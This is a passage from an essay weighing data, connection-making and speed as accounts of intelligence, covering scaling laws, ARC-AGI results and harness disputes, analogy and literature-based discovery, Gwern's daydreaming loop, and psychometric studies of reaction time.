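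In the replication, β is about 0.37 and E is about 1.82. Doubling the data then cuts the data term by 22%, compared with 18% under the original fit. But at Chinchilla's size the term itself is less than half as large, about 0.075 instead of 0.163, so doubling the data would lower the loss by about 0.017 instead of 0.029.

Hoffmann and colleagues' practical advice has held up better than their constants. They recommended increasing parameters and data at the same rate, which works out at about 20 training tokens per parameter. A 2020 scaling law had favoured larger models trained on relatively little text. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traced much of the disagreement to training settings that did not suit the smaller models. The published descriptions of Hoffmann and colleagues' models can be read as giving three parameter counts, which differ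 by up to 15.2%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the choice among them does not meaningfully change the advice.

The form of the law may still change. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified formula that usually predicts the loss more accurately. In one test of predictions far outside the fitted range, its error was about a sixth of the original formula's. In another, the two formulas were almost equally accurate.

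D also counts tokens but ignores their variety, which is half of what breadth of data means. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, for the same computing budget, the best model size is 40 billion parameters on one collection of text and 73 billion on another. It also found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as using new text, but that further repetition eventually adds nothing. The exponent therefore describes a particular body of text and cannot be used to predict what a new kind of material would add.

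### What a lower loss promises

A model with a lower loss is better at predicting text similar to its test text, and is usually more capable too. Chinchilla took about as much computation to train as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much training text. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher. This is good evidence for the data account, since Chinchilla gained ability from more text without more computation.

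Loss is an average over all tokens, though, and a few tokens can matter far more than the rest. Suppose the key idea of a 1,000-token proof depends on one token. A model that becomes twice as likely to produce that token lowers its average loss on the proof by only 0.0007, about a fortieth of the drop Chinchilla would get from training on twice as much text. Much of any fall in loss may come from better predictions of names, dates and common phrases.

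*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists several other complications, including "emergent" abilities, which are close to absent in small models and appear in larger ones. Some of this may be an effect of scoring, which can make gradual improvement on each step of a task look like a sudden new ability. If a task takes ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in 11% of cases, while one at 95% completes it in 60%.

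Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern called inverse scaling. On TruthfulQA, a 2021 test about common misconceptions, the larger models of the time generally gave fewer true answers, probably because they had learned the misconceptions better. A network can also memorise its training examples long before it generalises, a delay called grokking. For example, a small network can get every arithmetic problem in its training data right but fail on new ones until it has trained for much longer. A low loss also doesn't show that a model can combine facts it learned separately, so researchers have to test that directly.

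### Chollet's objection

The AI researcher François Chollet objected to the data account in principle in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that unlimited experience, or unlimited built-in knowledge, can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks and has almost no ability to generalise. Skill is only the output of intelligence. Intelligence itself is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, a system's score on his definition is

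(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (priors + experience)

averaged over a range of tasks. Priors are what the system knows about a task at the start, and experience is what it learns about the task afterwards. The difficulty of generalising measures how far the test cases differ from the cases it has seen. Suppose two programs begin with 10 units of priors and reach the same skill at the same task, one after 10 units of experience and the other after 990. The first divides by 20 and the second by 1,000, so the first is 50 times more intelligent at that task.

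This definition fits how people use the word "intelligence". *On the universal definition of intelligence* points out that adults call a child gifted more often for learning fast than for knowing many facts. The definition also explains why Block's look-up table seems unintelligent, since its priors contain every answer.

A defender of the data account can reply that broad learning makes later learning more efficient. Someone who knows Spanish and French learns Italian quickly, and a model trained on enough varied material might pick up a new game from a few moves. Whether Chollet's definition gives credit for this depends on what the denominator includes. If the only experience it includes is the moves in the new game, a company can make a model more intelligent under the definition by training it on more data. That is much harder to do if the denominator also includes everything relevant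 that the model learned in training.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that would be hard to master just by training on more data. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires more than basic ideas about objects, counting and geometry.

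For years the results favoured Chollet. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20% until 2024, even as developers trained language models on far more text. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly in March 2026. Scores rose when programs began to adapt to each puzzle, either by training briefly on its examples or by producing a long chain of reasoning before answering.

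ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses harder rules, and people need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. That spring, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%, compared with 60% for an average person, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry of 2025 reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. By November 2026, the highest score on ARC Prize's results page was 95.8%.

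The foundation believes that part of this rise came from developers training models on ARC-like data, deliberately or not. Developers can have a model invent and solve new puzzles of the same type, check the answers automatically and train the model on the reasoning that worked. Millions of such puzzles would cover most of the rules that a test could contain. The foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. This is ARC's own colour code, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. This shows that the model had learned from ARC material, but not how much of its score depended on it.

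### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, has a handful of actions and gets no instructions, so the player has to discover even the aim of the game. The foundation scores commercial models on private games that are deliberately unlike the public examples.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. Ten people tried each game, and the baseline for a level is the number of actions taken by roughly the middle performer among those who completed it. The score for a level is

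(human actions / AI actions)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the human number. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A score of 100% is more demanding than average human play, since OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
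|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

Astra has two scores because the foundation tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines, among other things, what the model remembers between moves. In July, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long game record, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead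 of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The foundation replied that it used one standard set-up to compare all models fairly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports results from two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". The results page does not list the harness for each entry, but its figure for GPT-6 comes from the adapter, so later scores near 100% may not be comparable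 with 62.7%.

Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. The Next Web is right to measure Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol as 7.8% to 62.7%, because both figures come from a standard harness. For a comparison with people, the adapter seems fairer, since human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The adapter also gives the model no hints about the games. Some harnesses do build in strategies, and the foundation found that the strategies transfer badly. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores therefore comes mostly from memory within a game, which neither more training data nor a faster chip would supply.

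### How each side reads the rise

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people may look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. The foundation calls Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not AGI, because the games it played are small and have fixed rules and clear endings. According to the foundation's analysis, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. This looks more like working out a new system than recalling one it already knew.

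A sceptic can still suspect that the results owe much to training data. The foundation warned at launch that developers could train models on large numbers of imitation games, and outsiders can't inspect what the companies trained on. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more general objection to such tests, arguing that a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class.

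The smaller models' scores on the results page are some evidence against a simple version of the data account. In autumn 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%. On ARC-AGI-3, they scored 2.6% and 72.4%. So two models can be almost equally good at a familiar type of puzzle but very unequal at learning a new game, which is the distinction Chollet drew. Differences in harness could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it.

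Programs that must run on modest hardware are also far behind. In the foundation's competition, entries get nine hours on a single graphics processor with no internet access. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a best score of 16.5% on the hidden games, up from 1.2% for the winner of the first milestone. An efficient method for learning new games would not necessarily need a huge model, so the large models' results probably depend on their size and training as well as a better way of learning.

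### A child's words and a model's tokens

People learn language from much less text than models do. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of language, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which is 10,000 times the child's total. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models (2025) on about 36 trillion tokens, which contain roughly 270,000 times as many words as the child encounters.

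The scaling law suggests that a model trained on a child's share of text, about 130 million tokens, would have a loss of nearly 4 even with unlimited parameters, because the data term alone is around 2.2. Its uncertainty at each token would be equivalent to choosing among about 50 equally likely tokens, compared with about seven for Chinchilla. This estimate applies the formula to far less text than was used to fit it, and assumes that the model is trained on each piece of text only once. The best BabyLM entries did better on some language tests than models trained on trillions of words. Grammar seems to need much less text than knowledge of the world does.

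The comparison is also unfair to the models in some respects. They learn dozens of languages, programming, law and medicine, which no child does. Children also see, touch and ask questions, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old's eyes have taken in more data than the largest models get from text. But children born blind learn to talk at about the usual age, so vision can't be the whole explanation.

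Evolution might supply the rest as priors, but the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while Chinchilla's parameters take up more than a hundred gigabytes. The genome has little room for a store of facts, so if evolution gave children an advantage, it was probably a better way of learning.

### Sutskever's claim

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, considers this difference fundamental. He said in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview (*Ilya Sutskever*, 25 November 2025) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". One of his examples was a coding model that introduces a second bug when it fixes the first, then brings back the first when it fixes the second. CTech reports that he compared such models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Another student practises for perhaps 100 hours, does nearly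 as well and has the better career. He also predicted that scaling models up another hundredfold would improve them but not transform them, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

The closest measurement since then is Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games it had never seen. ARC Prize reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and Live Science puts the average reduction at 51.7%. The claim that models generalise dramatically worse than people therefore no longer holds, at least for small games with fixed rules.

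But the test counts only actions in the game, not the thinking a model does between moves, what it learned beforehand, or what it costs to run. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize estimates that a human player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game. The two figures differ by a factor of about 500,000, though they are not strictly comparable because the price of a commercial model covers much more than electricity.

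Sutskever's student example is about how much practice a learner needs to become good, and Astra's result has little bearing on that. A test would need to have a person and a model learn the same new skill, after the model had learned from about as much experience as one person has.

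## Connection-making: what a new connection is and whether it is a kind of search

Learning from more material gives a mind more ideas to connect, but a person can know two facts for decades without relating them. People who think intelligence is mainly the ability to relate them often add that this ability is qualitatively different from computation. Whether they are right depends on how a mind finds a new connection, and in particular on whether it does so by search, which means generating candidates and testing them until one passes.

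### Association, analogy and blending

Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, distinguish three ways of combining familiar ideas. An association joins two ideas through a chain of others. In their example, the violin links Einstein, who played it, to Mozart. An analogy matches relations in one domain with relations in another, such as the immune system protecting the body as an army protects a nation. A blend merges parts of two ideas into a third that has properties of its own. A cyborg, for example, combines an organism with a machine, and its immune system might reject its own motor, a problem that no ordinary animal or machine has. The three overlap, since a blend usually relies on an analogy between its two parts.

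All three count as combinational creativity, one of the types of creativity that the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). She defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are new and valuable, where "new" can mean new to the person or new in history.

- Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. William Harvey did this when he described the heart as a pump.
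- Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style or theory, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finds out what its rules allow. A chemist who designs a new molecule by the known rules of bonding is exploring.
- Transformational creativity changes one of the rules. If the carbon atoms in every organic molecule form an open string, benzene makes no sense. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene is a closed ring, and so made a whole new branch of chemistry possible.

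An idea can belong to more than one type. Darwin combined Malthus's essay with what he knew about animals, and the result also removed the assumption that species are fixed. Boden admits that the border between exploration and transformation is unclear, because even a small rule change permits something the old rules did not.

### Structure mapping: the atom and the solar system

Analogy is the best understood of the three kinds of combination. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner set out rules for interpreting an analogy such as "the atom is like the solar system". The solar system is the base, the domain the hearer already understands, and the atom is the target. The hearer's knowledge of the base consists of attributes, which describe one object ("the sun is yellow"), and relations, which hold between two or more objects ("the planet revolves around the sun").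 A higher-order relation connects whole statements, as in "the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve around it".

The hearer then proceeds as follows.

1. Match the objects. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to an electron.
2. Discard the attributes. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow.
3. Try to carry the relations over, with the new objects in place of the old ones.
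4. Where there are too many relations, keep those that belong to a connected system and drop the isolated ones. Gentner calls this the systematicity principle.

| Statement about the solar system | Carried over to the atom? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The sun is yellow | No | It describes a single object |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | No | Nothing else in the system depends on it |
| The sun is more massive than the planet | Yes | It determines which object revolves around which |
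| The sun attracts the planet | Yes | It determines the motion |
| The attraction causes the planet to revolve | Yes | It connects the other relations |

"Hotter than" and "more massive than" have the same grammatical form, so only the fourth step separates them. The reason lies in the equations for the two systems:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / R² = m₁ × a₁ = m₂ × a₂ (sun and planet)

F = k × q₁ × q₂ / R² = m₁ × a₁ = m₂ × a₂ (nucleus and electron)

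Here F is the size of the attraction, m is mass, a is acceleration, q is electric charge, R is the distance between the objects, and G and k are constants. The two objects pull on each other equally hard, so the lighter one accelerates more and does most of the revolving. Mass therefore affects everything else in the system, while temperature appears in neither equation. A listener doesn't need to know the equations, only to sense that force, mass and motion depend on one another.

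This theory explains why counting shared features is a poor way to judge an analogy. "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. According to Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, researchers generally agree that people align relations this way and prefer connected systems of them.

The steps are explicit enough that in the 1980s Gentner and her colleagues wrote a program that follows them. This is evidence that analogy is computation, but the program starts from two descriptions that somebody has already chosen and written down, so it doesn't explain how a physicist thinks of the solar system in the first place. It also can't determine whether the result is true. By the physics of 1911, for example, an electron circling a nucleus should lose energy as radiation and spiral inwards in a tiny fraction of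 a second, so Niels Bohr had to add a rule about permitted orbits that has no counterpart in astronomy.

### Swanson's fish oil

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which small arteries in the fingers close up in the cold. Anyone with a good library could have made the same connection. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, Swanson went through the titles of two sets of medical papers by hand. One set showed that Raynaud's patients tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump together easily. The other showed that a fatty acid in fish oil reduces both blood viscosity and platelet clumping, but no paper had connected the two findings.

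The general pattern has three terms:

- A (fish oil) affects B (blood viscosity).
- B is associated with C (Raynaud's disease).
- No published work connects A with C.
- Hypothesis: A affects C.

*Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* describes B as the bridge between the two topics. Swanson used the same method to link magnesium with migraine, and arginine with the growth factor somatomedin C. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* points out that he was a mathematician and information scientist by training, not a physician. His success counts somewhat against the data account, because many specialists knew more medicine than he did. But a single reader who had learned both literatures would have had a better chance of seeing the link than the specialists who each knew one.

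The pattern yields many false hypotheses. Aspirin lowers fever and pneumonia comes with fever, but aspirin does not cure pneumonia. Someone has to test the link between A and C directly.

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College did so in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave 32 patients twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which, and timed how long each patient's finger kept its blood flow in the cold. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs without another disease, benefited. Of those whose attacks the doctors could trigger at the start, 5 of 11 on fish oil later had no attack in the same test, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil.

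Swanson (1989) presented the trial as support for his method in a letter to a journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*. The trial does support the method, but not strongly. If fish oil had no effect, chance would put at least five of those six patients in the fish-oil group about 12% of the time. The trial's summary also contains nothing about viscosity, so fish oil might help for a different reason from the one Swanson gave. His case does show that a plausible and apparently useful connection can remain unmade even when every part of it is in print.

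### Counting the combinations

If the parts are already there, one could try simply combining everything with everything. The number of pairs among *n* concepts is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

and the number of triples is

*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) / 6

A million concepts form about 5 × 10^11 pairs and 1.7 × 10^17 triples. A person who considered one pair per second without sleeping would need about 16,000 years to consider every pair. A computer that handled a million combinations per second would finish the pairs in six days but would need more than 5,000 years for the triples.

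The computer has only listed the pairs, and nearly all of them are worthless, so this supports the speed account less than it first seems to, even for pairs. Suppose one pair in a billion is valuable, which makes 500 good ones. An evaluator that recognises all 500 but wrongly accepts one worthless pair in a thousand will accept 500 million worthless pairs, so only about one accepted pair in a million will be good. For half of the accepted pairs to be good, the evaluator could wrongly accept only about one worthless pair in a billion.

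Boden made the same point without the numbers. A computer can combine stored concepts endlessly, she wrote, and the difficulty is to generate and prune the combinations so that many are interesting. JAPE, a 1990s program that made up riddles, managed this on a small scale ("What do you call a strange market? A bizarre bazaar"). Its network of over 30,000 units allows about 450 million pairs. JAPE searched only those that fitted one of its joke templates, which used the words' sounds, spelling and grammar as well as their meanings.

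In 2009, Boden thought combinational creativity was the hardest of the three types for AI, because no program had anything like an adult's stock of concepts and associations. Language models have since learned such a stock from text. This fairly counts in favor of the data account, because an evaluator that knows little about knitting, sleep or guilt cannot tell that Shakespeare's description of sleep as mending a torn sleeve is apt.

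### Poincaré: invention as choice

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré, in *L'Invention Mathématique* (1908), held that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, and that most are of no interest. "Invention is discernment, choice," he wrote. The best combinations often join distant fields, but so do many useless ones.

He supported this with his own work on what he named Fuchsian functions. He spent two weeks trying to prove that no such functions existed, then found a class of them during a sleepless night after drinking black coffee. Later he went on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He was certain at once, but checked the result when he got home.

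Poincaré thought that his unconscious mind formed many combinations, and that only those that appealed to his sense of mathematical beauty reached his attention. As evidence, he noted that when a sudden inspiration turned out to be false, it would usually have been elegant if true. A filter that selects for elegance would let such errors through, since proof is a separate and slower test. But this evidence is one man's memory of events more than twenty years earlier, and he called his explanation only a hypothesis.

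He also saw that the unconscious could not try every combination. He suggested that earlier conscious work sets a limited number of ideas in motion, so that only those ideas meet. The following table shows how much this and other restrictions would reduce the search.

| Which pairs to consider, out of a million concepts | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| All of them | 500 billion |
| Only pairs that include one chosen concept | 1 million |
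| Only pairs of 1,000 concepts in active use | 500,000 |
| Only pairs joining one chosen concept to others two links away, if each concept has 100 links | at most 10,000 |

The last row is Swanson's method, which starts from a disease and follows shared terms. Each restriction can also exclude the best answer. Following shared terms would probably never lead from the atom to the solar system, because the similarity between them is a pattern of relations.

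Poincaré denied that any machine, however perfect, could do this work, because he thought people feel the rules for choosing but cannot state them, so delicate are the rules. This was a good objection to machines that needed their rules written out, but it does not apply to neural networks that learn from examples. AlphaZero, for instance, learned to recognize promising chess moves without anyone writing down how to do it.

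### Newell and Simon: a better space to search

In insight, a change in how someone represents a problem makes the solution short, and choosing well among combinations does not fully explain this. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, described problem-solving as search through a problem space, made up of possible situations and the moves between them. On this view, an insight is a move to a better space. On the mutilated chessboard, the solver switches from searching among placements of dominoes to searching among descriptions of the board, until they find one that includes colour.

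Simon liked to illustrate the value of a good representation with a game. Two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and no number can be picked twice. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Most people find this hard to play well until they write the numbers in a square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do, so the game is the same as noughts and crosses. The number of possible positions has not changed, but players can now use what they already know about lines and forks. In Gentner's terms, the relation "add up to 15" corresponds to the relation "lie in a line".

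Simon's group also wrote a family of programs called BACON, which looked for laws in data. According to Boden, the programs first looked for a constant or a straight-line relation, and tried ratios and products only if that failed. A program with these rules can find Kepler's third law of planetary motion in a few steps. The law relates a planet's distance from the sun (*D*) to the time it takes to go round (*P*), both relative to the Earth's.

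| | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program computes their ratio, *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* and gets *D*²/*P*. That rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies those two terms and gets *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet.

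Kepler took years over this, but BACON had a great advantage. Boden reports that critics objected that its programmers had given it the question. They had chosen the variables and told it to expect a simple mathematical relation, whereas the real breakthrough of early modern science was to ask whether mathematics describes such events at all. The objection is sound, because BACON searched a small space that people had already prepared. But it leaves open whether preparing the space is also a kind of search.

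Finding the right description also seems to be the hard part for current models. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Schapiro and colleagues asked 35 language models to blend pairs of unrelated things, first describing a structure that both things share. For photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 suggested a porous carbohydrate material with pockets made by living gas exchange, which fits only bread. Models found a valid shared description 43.4% of the time, and when they did, they described a coherent new concept 97.1% of the time. Seventy-five people recruited online found a valid description only 12.8% of the time. Other language models judged the answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the two steps is large.

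### Gwern's daydreaming loop

Some people have proposed automating the whole process. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), was responding to a question from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about why models that know so much had made no major discoveries. He suggested that people keep forming connections in the background when they are not working on anything in particular, and that language models do not. He stressed that he did not know how the brain does this, but offered an algorithm as an example:

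1. Pick two items at random from a large store of facts and ideas.
2. Ask a language model to find a connection between them that is not obvious.
3. Ask a second model, the critic, to score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. If the scores are high enough, add the connection to the store.
5. Go back to step 1.

Using only pairs saves much work. If one of the three pairs within a triple is worth storing, the loop can later combine it with the third item. The loop would miss triples in which no pair is interesting, but Gwern thinks these may be too rare to matter. It also would not easily run out of pairs, since each new entry in a store of a million items creates a million more.

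Gwern guesses from the human case that the background work might cost up to 20 times as much as the ordinary work. He also writes that a good solution might cost about 100 times as much per task as the model alone. He does not derive either figure. Suppose that generating and judging one connection takes 1,000 tokens, at a price of one dollar per million tokens. Trying every pair of a million concepts would then cost about $500 million, which a large AI company could afford. Trying every triple would cost about $170 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

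Gwern doubts that sampling only what seems relevant would make the loop much more efficient, because the most valuable pairs may be the least likely ones. Poincaré, however, believed that choosing purely at random would almost never work. The cases above support Poincaré's view, because both he and Swanson started from a problem they were working on and connected it to a distant idea. But people remember and report such successes more readily than stray thoughts that led nowhere, so a few famous cases cannot show which view is right.

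The critic is the loop's weak point. Gwern relies on the fact that judging is often easier than generating, as when someone laughs at a pun they could not have made. This is true of puns and of proofs that a program can check, but much less so of medical hypotheses. A critic could have judged in seconds that Swanson's idea was plausible, but testing it took a 17-week trial.

A loop that keeps the highest-scoring results from a huge number of attempts also selects for the critic's mistakes. If one idea in a billion is excellent and one in a million is nonsense that the critic rates highly, the loop will store about a thousand pieces of nonsense for each excellent idea. It then makes new combinations from what it has stored. Gwern recognises the problem, calls the search "dangerously self-adversarial", and asks whether outside judges should review ideas before the loop saves them.

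Current critics are far from the required accuracy. Even when three of the judging models used by Schapiro and colleagues were unanimous, they agreed with human judgement only 75% of the time. Running many different models would also add less variety than one might hope, because about one in five of the concepts that models invented shared at least two properties with another model's concept for the same pair.

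### What remains of the difference in kind

None of these accounts requires anything a computer could not have. Programs can align relations, follow links between literatures, and learn from examples to judge what is promising. There is no good evidence that connection-making is "qualitatively different from computation" if that means it is not computation.

But calling connection-making search explains very little by itself. Any text is somewhere in the list of all possible texts, so writing *Hamlet* could be called a search too. This repeats the mistake in the universality argument. The description becomes informative only when it specifies where to look and how to recognise success, and most of the ability lies in those two things. If a computer can now try about 170 billion triples of concepts in a given time, one a million times faster could try every triple of a million concepts in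 that time, but it would still need an evaluator to select which to keep. A defender of the connection account can therefore say that the difference between good judgement and speed matters in practice, because more of one does not make up for a lack of the other.

Transformational creativity strengthens the objection to search. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Boden describes the deepest cases of creativity as those in which people think something they could not have thought before, given the conceptual spaces in their minds. A search inside the old space would never reach such an idea. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins replied that transformation is just exploration one level up, among possible sets of rules. Boden answers that transformation, unlike exploration, changes some of the space's rules, though she accepts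 that the rules for making those changes can stay fixed. Her distinction is useful but does not refute Wiggins, since a program that searches among sets of rules is still searching.

That kind of search can be short. If a theory consists of 20 explicit rules, there are only 20 ways to drop one and 190 ways to drop two. Kekulé dropped the rule that carbon atoms form an open string and kept the rule that each carbon atom forms four bonds. But people rarely have such a list. Boden notes that the rules of a conceptual space are usually implicit, and nobody tries dropping an assumption they have not noticed.

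Random changes can get around this because they do not require anyone to notice the assumption. Boden describes researchers at the University of Sussex who used an evolutionary program to design electronic circuits that oscillate. The program varied real circuits, kept the best ones and repeated the process. It produced a primitive radio receiver, which picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. The circuit's behaviour also depended on a soldering iron left plugged in. Nobody had included radio waves among the things the circuit could use, so this was a real transformation, produced by variation and testing. It was also an accident that the researchers could not have counted on.

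But too much freedom makes a program hard to steer. Karl Sims's 1991 graphics program could nest one image-generating program inside another, so it produced images quite unlike their predecessors. When people tried to steer it towards particular colours or shapes, unwanted features soon appeared. The sculptor William Latham allowed only small changes, and got images that he could not have imagined but that still looked like his own work.

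The evaluator is also least reliable for transformational ideas. People and programs learn to judge which ideas are promising from what has succeeded before, so an idea that breaks the accepted rules will often look like a mistake. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and monthly deaths fell from as many as 18% of mothers to around 2%. Many of his colleagues still rejected the idea because it did not fit their beliefs about the causes of disease. The death rate was a better guide than their judgement, but Semmelweis could measure the idea's effect on it only by trying the idea on a ward.

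## What human and animal minds show about speed and insight

Puzzles and chess programs show what speed and judgement can each do in principle, but not which of them makes one person more intelligent than another. Psychologists have studied this for more than a century, mostly by comparing how fast people do very easy tasks with how well they do hard ones. People who are faster at the easy tasks tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but the link is modest and speed may not be its cause.

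### The general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at mental arithmetic and at completing patterns of shapes. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that all such tests depend partly on one general factor, which he called g. In the simplest version of his model, a person's score on a test is

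score = λ × g + s

where λ (lambda) is how strongly the test depends on g, and s is everything that affects that test alone. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities go together, with 0 for no relation. If all the quantities are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests should be the product of their λs. A vocabulary test with a λ of 0.8 and a pattern test with a λ of 0.7 should therefore correlate at 0.56.

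The model fits test scores fairly well, but this doesn't show that the brain contains a single thing corresponding to g. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that similar correlations would appear if each test drew on many small abilities and shared some of them with other tests. This explanation would fit Hanson's view of intelligence.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes it, arranges abilities in three levels, with general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge, memory and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the base. Speed is one broad ability among several, both in this theory and in the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned their few points for speed only in reading, writing and arithmetic. The paper compares a mind to an engine whose weakest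 parts limit its power, so great speed would not make up for a lack of memory.

A defender of the speed account can reply, as the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued, that a more basic kind of speed underlies g. On his view, which *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin* summarises, all intelligence tests depend on elementary steps such as taking in a stimulus and fetching something from memory, so a person who completes those steps faster does better on every test.

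### Reaction time and inspection time

Psychologists measure elementary speed with tasks that anyone could do given enough time. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, used data from 2,196 people around Glasgow. In the simple task, people pressed a button whenever a zero appeared on a small screen. In the four-choice task, they rested two fingers of each hand on four buttons and pressed the one that matched the digit shown. Thirty-year-olds averaged 0.29 seconds in the simple task and 0.54 seconds in the four-choice one.

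In an inspection-time task, a screen briefly shows two vertical lines, one longer than the other, and then a pattern that covers them. The person says which line was longer and can take as long as they like to answer, so the speed of their hands doesn't affect the result. Their inspection time is the shortest exposure at which they are nearly always right.

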